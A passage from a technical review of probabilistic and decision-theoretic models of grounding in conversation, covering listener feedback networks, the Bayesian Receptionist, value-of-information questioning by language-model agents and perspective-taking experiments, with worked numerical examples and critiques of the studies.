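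Buschmeier and Kopp set their network's parameters by hand, based on theory and their impressions of annotated human conversations. The probabilities therefore reflect how the two researchers expected listeners to behave, and nobody had yet checked them against how often listeners who don't understand say "mhm". In 2011 they wrote that how to learn such a network was an open question.

### From one utterance to the next

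The 2011 sketch linked each utterance to the previous one, but the later working version started afresh each time. Buschmeier and Kopp (2014) added the link in *A Dynamic Minimal Model of the Listener for Feedback-based Dialogue Coordination*. Their program keeps only two copies of the network, one for the current stretch of speech and one for the next. When the speaker moves on, the posteriors of all six variables become priors for the new copy, and the program discards the old one. A single network that grew with the conversation would soon take too long to compute. The drawback is that the program retains the listener's earlier behavior only through its effect on the latest probabilities.

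They tried both versions on a real exchange in German, divided into nine steps. One speaker explains that badminton training has moved again, perhaps permanently, to between eight and ten in the evening. The listener says nothing for the first three steps, then gives a sign of understanding at each of the next three, none at the seventh and another at the eighth. Without the link, the estimates jump at every sign and return to their starting point at the seventh step. With the link, they fall gradually towards low during the opening silence, rise towards medium and high as the signs arrive, and fall only slightly at the seventh step.

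The linked version looks much more like what a sensible speaker would think, but the simulation does not measure what this speaker thought or what the listener understood. The opening drift is also questionable, because the model seems to count three silent steps as three separate pieces of negative evidence, when the listener may have been waiting for something to respond to. The arrows between copies join only the six hidden variables, so one "mhm" has no direct effect on the next, and repeated signs count in full. That does little harm here, because each sign responds to a new piece of information, but it would do more harm when Ben murmurs twice at the same instruction.

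The link between past and present understanding should also vary in strength. If the topic changes, how well someone understood the last remark is weak evidence of how well they will understand the next one. Buschmeier and Kopp propose a weight between 0 and 1 for each kind of transition, where 0.5 gives the past as much influence as all the present evidence combined, but they leave the values to later research.

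### A trial with 36 listeners

Buschmeier and Kopp (2018), in *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction*, tested the complete agent on 36 Bielefeld students. It read out calendar entries in six rounds, and after each round the participants wrote down what they remembered. Twelve participants had the attentive agent, which estimated their understanding and then continued, repeated the item or, if the estimate was unclear, asked which they wanted. When it needed more evidence, it paused, looked at them or said "okay?". Another twelve had an agent that asked after every item whether to repeat it, and the last twelve had one that always continued to the next item. A person watching the participants typed in the properties of each sign they gave, so the study did not test whether a machine can recognise signs such as nods.

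People gave the attentive agent a median of 1.93 signs per item, against 0.56 for the agent that never adapted and 0.41 for the one that always asked. (The paper also gives a mean of 0.1 for the last group, which can't be right if half the group was at 0.41 or above.) Prompting does not explain the whole difference, because nearly half of the signs to the attentive agent were unprompted, and those alone amounted to 0.91 per item. People seem to stop giving signs to an agent that doesn't react, so a system that ignores the signs will soon have fewer to learn from.

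Participants also rated the attentive agent higher than the other two at telling whether they had understood and at helping them with difficulties. Its ratings for attentiveness to their needs were not clearly higher than those of the agent that always asked.

In *Efficient communication through attentive speaking* (Buschmeier and Kopp, 2018), people remembered more with the attentive agent than with the one that never adapted, but less than with the one that always asked. The length of its conversations also fell between the other two. Recall divided by time was 1.18 times as high as for always asking, but only 0.55 times as high as for never adapting. This ratio rewards speed and ignores how much the listener needs to remember, which is what a grounding criterion is about, so someone who has to attend all of these meetings would probably prefer the slower agent.

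The trial shows that responding to signs of understanding matters to listeners. It can't show that the network was needed, because no group had an agent that responded to the same signs using a simpler rule, such as repeating an item whenever the user frowned.

### One bit about the partner

Galati and Brennan proposed one of the simplest partner models. As Buschmeier and Kopp describe it in *A model for dynamic minimal mentalizing in dialogue* (2014), a speaker can manage with a single bit of information, such as whether the listener has heard something before. Ana would only need to remember whether she has told Ben which box is the bridge. If she has, she says "the bridge", and if not, she describes the box.

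A one-bit record takes little computation and needs no likelihoods. It also can't count evidence twice, because marking something as heard a second time changes nothing. But suppose Ana did tell him last spring, when he was half listening. The bit is set to yes, just as it would be if he had written the answer down. When he asks "the grey one?", she can only leave the bit at yes or change it to no. Buschmeier and Kopp propose their network as a compromise between one bit and a full record of common ground. It has a fixed number of variables, so it still takes little computation, but it can distinguish a listener who probably heard from one who certainly understood. Their evidence does not settle whether human speakers use one bit or a graded estimate like the network's.

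### Questions, evidence and facts

Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, graded evidence without using numbers and tracked a group instead of one listener. In their recordings, ten groups of three people use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. The program sorts claims into three banks, for open questions, claims with some evidence, and facts the group accepts. It starts with 25 questions, one for each pairing of a block with a possible weight. A statement moves a claim into the evidence bank, and an acceptance makes it a fact. For example, one person says that the red and blue blocks look "fairly equal", and another says "yeah, I suppose". The group already knows that the red block weighs 10 grams, so the program adds as a fact that the blue one does too.

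The program has to label each utterance as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt, using the words, tone of voice, gestures and handling of the blocks. The researchers compared its evidence and fact banks with human annotations, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Averaged over the ten groups, the two banks together scored 0.89, but the fact bank alone scored only 0.43. The combined score is inflated because, in this version, the program took the content of each utterance from the annotators' labels. The low fact bank score reflects how hard it is to tell whether people have accepted something. For example, the program labeled "yeah they're together" an acceptance when it was a new statement, and "so okay" a statement when it was an acceptance. When the program used only words, the fact bank scored 0.30, so the other signals helped on average, although four groups scored higher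 without them.

Only 271 of the 1,822 utterances had one of the three labels, and just 15 of those were doubts, so the program had few examples to learn from. The human annotators also agreed with each other only moderately. The rules make a claim a fact for all three people as soon as one of them accepts it. This loses the hesitation in "I suppose" and counts the third person, who said nothing, as convinced. Khebour and colleagues suggest a separate set of banks for each speaker.

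### When new evidence should overturn an old reading

Once two people have settled on a reading, they have to decide how much a remark that doesn't fit should count against it. Under Bayes' rule, how far the remark lowers their estimate depends on how much evidence they already had. If Ben is an engineer and Ana's estimate is already 0.95, "the grey one?" lowers it only to 0.82, not to 0.33.

Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Surprise*, studied the question with a different rule, in a paper from August. They used PhotoChat, a collection of conversations in which one person has a photo that the other cannot see until it is shared, and kept only the turns before that point. Their program divides the photo into 49 regions and holds a distribution over them, which stands for what the conversation has been about. (It therefore works from the photo itself, which the human listener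 did not have.) Each new utterance yields a distribution of its own, and the program takes a weighted average:

new state = (1 − ρ) × old state + ρ × distribution for the new utterance

A low ρ preserves the old reading and a high ρ revises it. Liu and colleagues trained four policies that set ρ differently, and tested each by having it pick the right photo from several hundred.

| Policy | How it sets ρ | Right photo first | Right photo in top ten | Median rank of right photo |
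|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow accumulation | Always 0.1 | 11.8% | 42.4% | 16 |
| Fixed rate | Always 0.1, with extra training goals for when to keep and when to change the state | 11.7% | 42.6% | 16 |
| Mismatch-driven | Rises as the new utterance diverges from the old state | 0.9% | 8.6% | 184 |
| Uncertainty-sensitive | Learned from five signals, including mismatch and entropy | 11.2% | 41.8% | 16 |
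| No tracking | Averages all utterances, with no training on the task | 8.7% | 26.3% | 73 |
| Random choice | None | 0.1% | 1.1% | 447 |

The mismatch-driven policy did far worse than no tracking. In the two conversations that Liu and colleagues plot, its ρ rose sharply at the first surprising remark and then fell almost to zero, so the program switched to a new reading and stopped updating. By contrast, the uncertainty-sensitive policy revised less when an utterance diverged more from the old state (a correlation of −0.94) and more when the utterance was spread more thinly over the photo (0.56). Liu and colleagues conclude that listeners may hold on to a reading through local mismatches and revise it only when uncertainty has built up.

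The results support the first half of this better than the second. Revision was associated with uncertainty in the newest utterance, but had a weak correlation in the other direction with uncertainty in the accumulated state (−0.18). The two strong correlations may also be partly the same finding, since an utterance spread evenly over all 49 regions can't diverge far from any earlier state. The policy also didn't learn on its own that revision should be rare. Its average ρ was 0.148, and training heavily penalized straying from 0.15. Most importantly, it did no better at finding photos than a constant ρ of 0.1.

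Averaging also treats repetition differently from Bayes' rule. An "uh-huh" on its own points to 0.67, so once Ana's estimate is 0.67, averaging in more of them leaves it there. That is close to right if Ben is only being polite, but much too cautious if each "uh-huh" is a considered answer. "The grey one?" on its own points to 0.2, and with a ρ of 0.1 it would lower her estimate only from 0.67 to 0.62, hardly enough to make her stop and describe the box.

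The PhotoChat speakers cooperate and seldom need to repair a serious misunderstanding, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may favour policies that keep the earlier interpretation. They plan to test the four policies next on conversations in which older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, reminisce about shared photographs.

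## Deciding when understanding is good enough

After Ben's first "uh-huh", Ana is 67% sure that he knows which box is the bridge. A second "uh-huh", if it were independent of the first, would make her 80% sure. To decide whether to go on, she also needs to know how much trouble it would be to ask and how much trouble it would cause if she were wrong.

Suppose that if she goes on and Ben is lost, he unplugs the router, and the two of them spend four minutes getting the network back. Call this cost m. She could instead ask "which box are you going to restart?" and correct him if he names the wrong one, which takes a minute whatever he answers. Call this cost c. If p is the probability that Ben knows the box, going on has an expected cost of (1 − p) × m, because Ana pays m only when he is lost. Going on is the better choice when this is less than c, which means when

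p > 1 − c/m

With c = 1 and m = 4, the threshold is 0.75. At 0.67, Ana would lose 1.33 minutes on average by going on, so she should ask. At 0.80, she would lose 0.8 minutes, so she should go on.

The rule turns Clark and Brennan's criterion, "sufficient for current purposes", into a numerical threshold that depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If Ana is about to have Ben wipe the bridge's settings, and a mistake would take an hour to fix, the threshold rises to 0.98. Even the engineer's "uh-huh", which left her estimate at 0.95, would not be enough. If asking would take as long as fixing the mistake, the threshold is 0 and she should never ask.

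The costs can also change during a call. In the Bayesian Receptionist, a front-desk prototype from 1999, each further question about the same request costs more than the last, and Paek and Horvitz suggest that the rise may be exponential. If Ana's questions cost 1 minute, then 2, then 4, because Ben is losing patience, her threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 0. After two questions she would go on however unsure she was. Many people do this, but it makes sense only when a mistake would cost little. If the mistake would cost an hour, a third question would still be worth asking at any probability below 0.93.

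### The formal grounding criterion

Ana's rule assumes that a question costs the same whether or not Ben is lost, and that it always clears up the trouble. Horvitz and Paek needed neither assumption in their formal version of the grounding criterion. Thompson (2009), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Grounding for Referential Communication Tasks*, sets it out from the side of a listener who can either ask for a repair or let the utterance pass. The listener may or may not have understood, so there are four outcomes, each with its own utility. For Ana, who is choosing between asking Ben and going on, the utilities so far are:

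| | Ben knows the box | Ben is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks | −1 | −1 |
| Ana goes on | 0 | −4 |

If Ben is lost, asking gains Ana 3, the difference between −1 and −4. Call this benefit B. If he knows the box, asking wastes 1. Call this W. The two choices have the same expected utility when p × W = (1 − p) × B, so the crossover is at

p* = B / (B + W)

With B = 3 and W = 1, this is 0.75 again. But suppose that when Ben is lost, Ana needs an extra minute to explain the boxes, so asking takes her 2 minutes in that case. B falls to 2, and the crossover falls to 0.67. After one "uh-huh" she would have no reason to prefer either choice.

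Horvitz and Paek's method gives a criterion for sufficient understanding once somebody supplies the four utilities. Its weak point is that choosing these utilities requires the same judgement about what is "sufficient" that Clark and Brennan left to the people talking.

### Quartet and the Bayesian Receptionist

A receptionist faces Ana's problem as a listener, and has to estimate whether she has understood the visitor. If she hasn't, it helps to know why, because different failures call for different repairs, as with Billie's listeners. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013) describes Quartet, an architecture for spoken dialogue systems that Paek and Horvitz first presented in 2000. Quartet divides understanding into four levels, which they took from Clark.

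| Level | What has to go right | Failure state | Repair that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | The listener attends while the speaker acts | Channel failure | Ask for a repeat |
| Signal | The listener identifies the words or gesture | Signal failure | Ask for a repeat |
| Intention | The listener recognises what the speaker means | Intention failure | Confirm the best guess |
| Conversation | The listener takes up the activity that the speaker proposes | Conversation failure | Troubleshoot, or end the conversation |

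The top level is less obvious than the others. A visitor who says "I have to go to the North Campus" is proposing that the receptionist call a shuttle, and the receptionist could understand the sentence perfectly without taking up the proposal.

Quartet has two modules and a control system around them. The Maintenance Module covers the channel and signal levels. It combines the speech recogniser's confidence, the output of a language parser and a camera's estimate of whether the user is looking at the screen. From these, and from its estimate a moment earlier, it computes probabilities for four states: both levels are working, neither is, or only one of them is. The Intention Module computes probabilities for what the user wants. The Conversation Control combines the two results into a distribution over five grounding states, which are "okay" and the four failures in the table. It then works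 out the expected utility of each possible response a:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of grounding state s, U(a, s) is the utility of response a in that state, and the sum runs over the five states. The system chooses the response with the highest total. The full version also accounts for whether the user is talking to the system at all. Ana's calculation has the same form, but with two states and two responses.

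In one run, a visitor looks into the Receptionist's camera and says "I've got a friend up on the third floor", hesitates, and asks whether to call him or whether the Receptionist can get him. The speech recogniser garbles this badly, and the most likely goal, with a probability of about one half, is that the visitor wants directions. A program that acted on its best guess would have given directions to someone who wanted a friend fetched. But the visitor is clearly paying attention and the words are hard to parse, so the Maintenance Module finds that the channel is open but the signal is not getting through. (Paek and Horvitz print this state as "no channel but signal", which must be a slip.) Signal failure becomes the most likely grounding state, and the best response is to ask for a repeat, so the Receptionist apologises that it may not have heard properly and asks the visitor to say it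 again. Mentioning its hearing lets the visitor know to speak more clearly, whereas asking for more information might only have produced more speech that the recogniser would mishear.

Recognition errors do not always lead to a clarifying question. Another visitor asks the Receptionist to contact Fred Smith, and the recogniser transcribes "Can you contact him?" as "way you contact in". The goal is still clear enough, so the Receptionist says it will call him.

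The four levels also help with speech that is not meant for the system. Paek and Horvitz built a second prototype, Presenter, which changes the slides during a talk. When the lecturer turns to the audience, Presenter still picks up the words clearly, but the camera shows that the channel is closed, so ignoring the words usually has a higher expected utility than acting on them. In another run, the user keeps rejecting what Presenter does. At first, the repair with the highest expected utility is to confirm its guess, because a correction suggests that it misidentified the user's intention. After the third turn, troubleshooting has a higher expected utility than confirming, because the repeated failures make it likely that the whole conversation has gone wrong.

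These are selected runs of prototypes. Paek and Horvitz built the first networks by hand, using variables that psychologists had found important, and were starting to refine them with user data. They did not report how often the Receptionist chose the right response, whether visitors got what they came for, or whether a few fixed rules would have worked as well. The runs show that the design can produce sensible behaviour for reasons we can inspect, but not how reliably.

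Paek and Horvitz's 1999 paper gives some evidence of how much people mind different kinds of repair. It describes a questionnaire in which 104 people at Stanford imagined a receptionist who had not understood them. They clearly preferred being asked to repeat the request to being told "I'm sorry, I need more information." One explanation is that people mind repairing a failure of meaning more than a failure of hearing. Paek and Horvitz concluded that a system might do better to pretend it had not heard the words when it had actually failed to understand their meaning. This would irritate visitors less, but they would then repeat the same words more clearly to a system that had already heard them. Paek and Horvitz were also considering the opposite hypothesis, that people prefer repairs that specify the source of the uncertainty.

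### What a question is worth

Ana could ask "okay?" instead of "which box are you going to restart?" It would take less time, but a "yeah" would tell her less. The value of information is how much better she can expect her decision to turn out if she gets the answer before deciding.

Suppose a "yeah" has the same likelihoods as Ben's first "uh-huh". Ana's probability that Ben has understood is 0.67, and her best choice is the full question, at a cost of 1 minute. If she says "okay?" first, she will hear "yeah" two times in three. That raises her probability to 0.80, so she goes on, at an expected cost of 0.8 minutes. The other third of the time, her probability falls to 0.40 and she asks the full question. Her expected cost is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 1, or about 0.87 minutes. Saying "okay?" first therefore saves 0.13 minutes, or 8 seconds, before counting the time it takes to say. She should say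 it if it takes less time than that.

Now suppose that Ben says "yeah" mostly out of politeness, so that hearing it raises Ana's estimate only to 0.68 and silence lowers it to 0.40. She would ask the full question in either case, so the "okay?" has no value. It also has no value if she starts at 0.95, since even silence would leave her at 0.86, still above the threshold. A question can reduce entropy without changing what the speaker does next, so choosing questions by expected information gain, as some work on language models does, can give different results from choosing them by their value for the decision.

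The Receptionist uses the same analysis to choose what to ask about. In one demonstration, for which Paek and Horvitz typed in the words, a visitor says "I uh …I need …how do I get to building 25?" The most likely goal is a shuttle and directions are almost as likely, but neither is probable enough to act on. The analysis finds that asking about the word "directions" would be most useful, so the Receptionist asks whether the visitor wanted directions. Each question also has a starting penalty, which is fairly small for asking about a particular word and larger for asking about the concept of transportation, because that question could be inappropriate.

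An exact calculation would consider every possible sequence of questions and answers. Quartet uses a greedy version that considers only the next piece of evidence. Paek and Horvitz cite earlier work that found this a reasonable approximation, but it can miss useful combinations of evidence. Suppose Ana is at 0.5. One "yeah" would take her to 0.67, still below the threshold, so the greedy analysis assigns no value to asking "okay?" once, and she never asks. Two independent "yeah"s would take her to 0.80, and the chance of hearing both is 0.4. Asking twice would cut her expected cost from 1 to 0.92.

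Planning several turns ahead avoids this. DeVault and Stone, in *Pursuing and Demonstrating Understanding in Dialogue*, describe one way to do it, the partially observable Markov decision process. This method derives a strategy for long-term success from the probabilities of what each utterance will achieve and what evidence will follow. They point out that such models assume the system can work out what any new utterance would contribute, which is hard if the system can say anything.

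### What a reply takes for granted

The evidence considered so far has been a nod, an "uh-huh" or a recogniser's confidence score. Replies with more content can reveal much more about what the other person understood, if the model represents how a sensible reply connects to what came before. Stone and Lascarides argue in *Coherence and Rationality in Grounding* that earlier probabilistic systems left out this connection. Those systems estimated what the user wanted but usually did not infer whether the user had understood them.

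In one joke, three old people are in a bus shelter. One says "Windy, en'it?", the second answers "No it's not, it's Thursday", and the third says "So am I" and suggests a drink. Nobody reports a problem, but anyone overhearing them can work out what each one misheard. The second speaker's reply makes sense as a correction if he heard "Wednesday", so the relation between the two remarks is evidence about how he heard the first one.

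Coherence alone does not settle the matter, because the conversation as a whole makes no sense. The listener also has to assume that people choose reasonable replies to what they think they heard, and to know that "windy" sounds like "Wednesday". Earlier theories of coherence handled agreement well but had no good way to rank the many possible misunderstandings. Stone and Lascarides therefore combine the two kinds of knowledge with Bayes' rule:

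posterior(z) ∝ prior(z) × Σ P(move | z) × P(words | context after the move)

Here z is the partner's state of mind, the probability he gives to each reading of the last remark. The sum runs over the moves he might be making, such as correcting, explaining or asking for clarification. P(move | z) is the probability that someone in that state would choose the move, which is very low if the move would make no sense to him. The last term is the probability that he would express the move in the words he used.

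One reply can greatly change a speaker's estimate of what her listener heard. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first speaker is 95% sure her friend heard "windy". If he did, the chance of his answering "No it's not, it's Thursday" is perhaps one in a thousand, but if he heard "Wednesday", it might be three in ten. His giving that answer raises the probability that he heard "Wednesday" from 0.05 to 0.94. Similarly, if Ben responded to "restart the bridge" with "won't that cut off the wifi?", his objection would make most sense if he had his hand on the router.

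A reply can also show understanding without stating it. In another of their examples, Mark tells Karen and another friend that he and Karen are having a fight after she went out with Keith and not him. Karen replies, "Wul Mark, you never asked me out." By explaining why she went out with Keith, she accepts that she did, and apparently also that this caused the fight. People tend not to commit themselves to things they are unsure they have understood, so her reply is good evidence that she understood Mark. Clarification questions instead show uncertainty. When a customer asks for "one of the small reducers" and the assistant asks whether it should go from big to small or from small to big, the question shows that he is undecided between exactly those two readings.

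DeVault and Stone add that a follow-up remark can provide such evidence whether or not the listener intends it to. Their example is a buyer who asks who "evaluates" a property and is told "the surveyor for the building society". The buyer can tell from the answer that the other person is thinking of a mortgage valuation, and explains that the question was about the asking price.

Stone and Lascarides worked through their examples by hand and did not build a system. Their argument depends mostly on how likely a person in a given state is to choose each move, but they give no values for these probabilities. They call the account preliminary until someone has implemented, trained and evaluated it. A working system would also need to recognise explanations and corrections reliably, which is much harder than detecting a nod.

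### Grounding in small steps

The choice between asking and going on comes after an utterance. Speakers also decide beforehand how much trouble to take over it. Traum and Dillenbourg proposed a formula for comparing such efforts in the late 1990s, which Thompson reproduces. The utility of performing an act α to ground some content μ is proportional to

GC(μ) × (Gα(μ) − G(μ)) / C(α)

GC(μ) is the grounding criterion for the content, which here measures how much it matters that the content gets across. G(μ) is how well grounded the content is before the act, Gα(μ) is how well grounded it will be afterward, and C(α) is the effort the act takes. An act is therefore most useful when the content is important and the act grounds it much better with little effort.

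Thompson objects that the terms are underspecified and that the formula does not follow from any general theory of how two people act together. Because the formula gives only a proportion, it can rank two acts but cannot determine whether either is worth doing. It also undervalues checks. If G is the probability that Ben knows the box, asking "okay?" raises G to 0.80 two times in three and lowers it to 0.40 otherwise. The average is 0.67, the same as before the check. On this reading, the formula gives the check no utility, although it was worth 8 seconds to Ana because it improved her decision.

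In Thompson's alternative, a helper knows the right setting for a lock and a worker has to set it. The helper can send a cheap message, which costs C and has a probability ε of being misunderstood, or a more precise one, which costs C′ and has a smaller probability ε′. Both players gain M if the worker gets it right and lose L if he doesn't, and both bear the cost of the message. The expected payoff of the cheap message is (1 − ε)M − εL − C, and the precise one has the same form. Comparing them, the helper should pay for precision when

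(C′ − C) / (M + L) < ε − ε′

Suppose Ana could have said "restart the flat grey box by the window", which would have taken 1 more minute but reduced the chance of a mistake from 0.33 to 0.05. With M + L at 4, the left side of the inequality is 0.25 and the right side is 0.28, so the longer phrase is just worth using. It would not be worth using if it reduced the chance of a mistake only to 0.10. The inequality also corrects Traum and Dillenbourg's formula. When M + L replaces GC in their expression, the inequality is equivalent to the rule that a speaker should perform the act when the expression is greater than 1.

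If the precise message gets through, both players reach common p-belief, the weaker substitute for common knowledge, at level 1 − ε′. Thompson defines the grounding criterion as the level the players believe they have reached when both choose as well as they can, so nobody has to stipulate it. This level differs from Horvitz and Paek's crossover. In the example, Ana would go on at any confidence above 0.75, but the phrase worth using raises her confidence to 0.95. If the message is misunderstood, the helper is as confident as when it gets through, and the worker is equally confident of the wrong setting.

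Thompson uses the model to explain why people deliver descriptions in instalments. In one experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a speaker describes a figure as "the one with the triangle to the right", waits for an "okay", and only then adds "With the square connected to it." Thompson assumes that every extra turn carries a fixed penalty and that the chance of a mistake rises steeply, in an S-shaped curve, with the number of details in one instalment. For a description with ten details, the best choice is ten instalments if turns carry no penalty and about three if the penalty per turn is a tenth of the value of success. A larger penalty for mistakes or a noisier channel makes more instalments worthwhile. Thompson acknowledges that the shapes of these curves are guesses, but most of the predictions depend only on their general direction.

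Thompson tested two of the predictions on 12 pairs of students, who solved jigsaw puzzles together through a text link. A helper could see the finished puzzle, and a worker had to pick the right three pieces out of twelve similar ones. Messages scrolled across the screen and disappeared. In half of the puzzles, Thompson made turns take longer by slowing the text to a third of its speed and locking the keyboard until each message had scrolled past. He also raised the penalty for mistakes for half of the pairs by sending them back to the beginning if they picked one wrong piece.

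| Helpers' messages | Quick turns | Slow turns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 493 | 232 |
| Average words per message | 8.4 | 17.6 |
| Total words | 3,926 | 3,989 |

The helpers used almost the same number of words in both conditions, but divided them into less than half as many messages when turns were slow, as the model predicts. Some of the drop may be mechanical, though, since a locked keyboard prevents quick messages even when the helper wants to send them. Thompson also notes that slow text was easier to read, so the manipulation made long messages safer as well as making turns slower. Both changes favor fewer, longer messages, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

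The penalty for mistakes had no significant effect on the number or length of messages. This was the more important test for the grounding criterion, because it examined whether people take more care when more is at stake. Thompson suggests that the threat was too weak to matter. The pairs made only 16 wrong choices against 144 right ones, and with three pieces to place, starting again set them back little. For the first piece, the two penalties were effectively the same. Workers sent somewhat shorter messages when the penalty was heavier, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and with only six pairs in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

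### Language model agents

Systems built on large language models face the same choice when a user asks them to "book a flight to London" without giving a budget or a time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the greedy analysis to these systems in *Value of Information*, replacing Paek and Horvitz's hand-built networks with the language model's own estimates.

The agent first prompts the model for a probability distribution over what the user might want. It then computes the expected utility of the best immediate action. Candidate questions must be yes/no or multiple choice. For each one, the model estimates how likely each answer is and gives a new distribution assuming that answer. The agent averages the value of the best action over the possible answers and subtracts the value of acting immediately. If the best question is worth more than its cost c, the agent asks it and starts again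 with the real answer; otherwise, it acts.

They compared this with four other policies: never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The tasks were:

- a guessing game that mixed finding one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient chats, worth 10
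- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices
- shopping on a simulated website from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt"

The mixed guessing game shows why one confidence threshold can't suit every task. By Ana's rule, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent should stop asking and guess at 0.95 confidence for an animal, but only at 0.995 for a disease. In a case study with that penalty, the new method kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the confidence policy had stopped.

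With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best of the other policies in 18 of 20 conditions. Both exceptions were with Gemini on the guessing game, where Dong and colleagues varied the penalty for asking a question. They tuned the other policies over nine settings and compared the method with the best setting for each penalty.

| Cost per question | Best rival policy | Rival's score | Value of information | Difference |
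|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 0.9 confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 0.9 confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 0.5 confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues describe the lead of 1.36 points as a gain in high-cost settings, but it comes at the middle of the five costs. At the two highest, the method loses by nearly a point, and at 0.20 it does worse than an agent that never asks anything. The agent asks only when it expects the answer to help by more than the cost of asking, so if the model's probabilities were right, it would on average do at least as well as one that never asks. Its worse result suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help, though chance may also have contributed. Choosing the highest of several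 rough estimates also tends to favour questions whose value the model has overestimated.

Their check of the probabilities fits this explanation. The models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where a correct answer is worth ten times as much. An agent that relies on inaccurate probabilities will make its worst decisions about whether to ask when the stakes are highest. A confidence threshold tuned on the task can partly correct for these inaccuracies.

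The method needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to set the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question, whereas the Receptionist's penalty rose with each question about the same request. They also chose the penalty values themselves, so the results do not show how much a real user would mind being asked.

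## Weighing one's own view against the shared view

In the models so far, Ana acts on her estimate of what Ben knows, but people do not always act on such estimates. Suppose Ben has a TV box on his desk that is smaller than the other three boxes, and he knows that Ana has never heard of it. When she says "restart the small one", she must mean the smallest of the boxes she knows about. Ben can work this out, but he may still reach for the TV box. Although he is right about what Ana knows, his privileged knowledge (what he knows and she does not) has affected how he interprets her words.

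Psychologists have studied how people weigh their own view against the shared view mostly with the director task. Two people sit on either side of an upright grid with objects in its cells, and one of them, the director, tells the other which objects to move. Some cells are closed on the director's side, so the listener knows that the director can't see the objects in them. In the critical trials, one of these hidden objects also fits the director's words, often better than the object the director means.

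### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked the eyes of 20 listeners as they followed instructions from a director, a research assistant with a script. In one trial, the listener could see three candles of different sizes, but the director could not see the smallest. When he said "Now put the small candle above it," he meant the smaller of the two he could see, which was the listener's middle one. In the control version, a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle, so no hidden object matched his words.

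When the hidden object fitted the words, listeners looked at the closed cell for 420 milliseconds on average, compared with 178 when it did not, and their median time to settle on the right object rose from about 2.1 seconds to 2.8. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials and moved it in 17%, while nobody reached for it in the control version. Another 40 listeners hid the objects themselves beforehand, so they were unlikely to have forgotten what the director couldn't see, but they still went for the wrong object 20% of the time. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes interpret words egocentrically, from their own point of view, then correct the result using what they know about the speaker.

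Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, found that listeners took the speaker's view into account almost at once. Their method used the fact that size words suggest a comparison. If there are two ducks of different sizes but only one box, a listener who hears "pick up the big…" expects "duck", because "big" isn't needed to identify the only box. The 16 listeners saw a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. When the speaker and listener could both see all four, listeners had to wait for the noun. When only the listener could see the small box, they favoured the duck while the speaker was still saying "big". If they had relied on their own view, which contained two pairs, they would have had to wait for the noun here too.

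They still had the small box in mind, though. After identifying the duck, they looked at the hidden cell more often when it held the small box than when it held something unrelated, such as a bar of soap.

The hidden objects play different roles in the two experiments. The hidden candle is the best match for the director's words. The hidden small box does not fit the word "big" and matters only because it makes the big box one of a pair that differ in size.

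### One weight for both results

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016), in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains*, proposed that listeners use both views at the same time and give each a weight. A view supplies a domain of reference, the set of objects from which a phrase has to single one out. The shared domain contains what both people can see, and the listener's own domain contains everything he can see. If RE is the referring expression, such as "the small candle", the model is

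P(object | RE) ∝ w × P(RE | object, shared) × P(object | shared) + (1 − w) × P(RE | object, own) × P(object | own)

P(RE | object, shared) is the probability that a speaker would use the phrase for this object if she had to distinguish it from the others in the shared domain. P(object | shared) is the prior probability that she would mention the object at all, which is zero for an object outside the domain. The two terms after (1 − w) are the same quantities for the listener's own domain. The weight w says how much the shared domain counts. (The original formula puts its weight, α, on the own domain, so w is 1 − α.)

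Suppose that w = 0.7 in the candle trial and, for simplicity, that the candles are the only objects. The shared domain has two candles and the own domain has three. Suppose also that all the candles in a domain are equally likely beforehand, and that speakers say "the small candle" 90% of the time for the smallest candle in the domain and never for any other.

- Middle candle: 0.7 × 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0 × 1/3 = 0.315
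- Hidden candle: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.09

Dividing each by their sum gives 0.78 for the middle candle, which is the right one, and 0.22 for the hidden one.

Suppose the listener in the duck trial has heard only "the big", and that speakers use "big" nine times in ten for the larger of a pair and one time in ten for an object with no partner. The listener's own domain has four objects, and the shared domain has three because it lacks the small box.

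- Big duck: 0.7 × 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.278
- Big box: 0.7 × 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.091

Before hearing the noun, the listener gives the duck a probability of 0.75. With the same weight, the listener both anticipates the duck and is drawn towards the hidden candle. Other weights give the following results.

| Weight on the shared domain | Probability of the hidden candle after "the small candle" | Probability of the big duck after "the big" |
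|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

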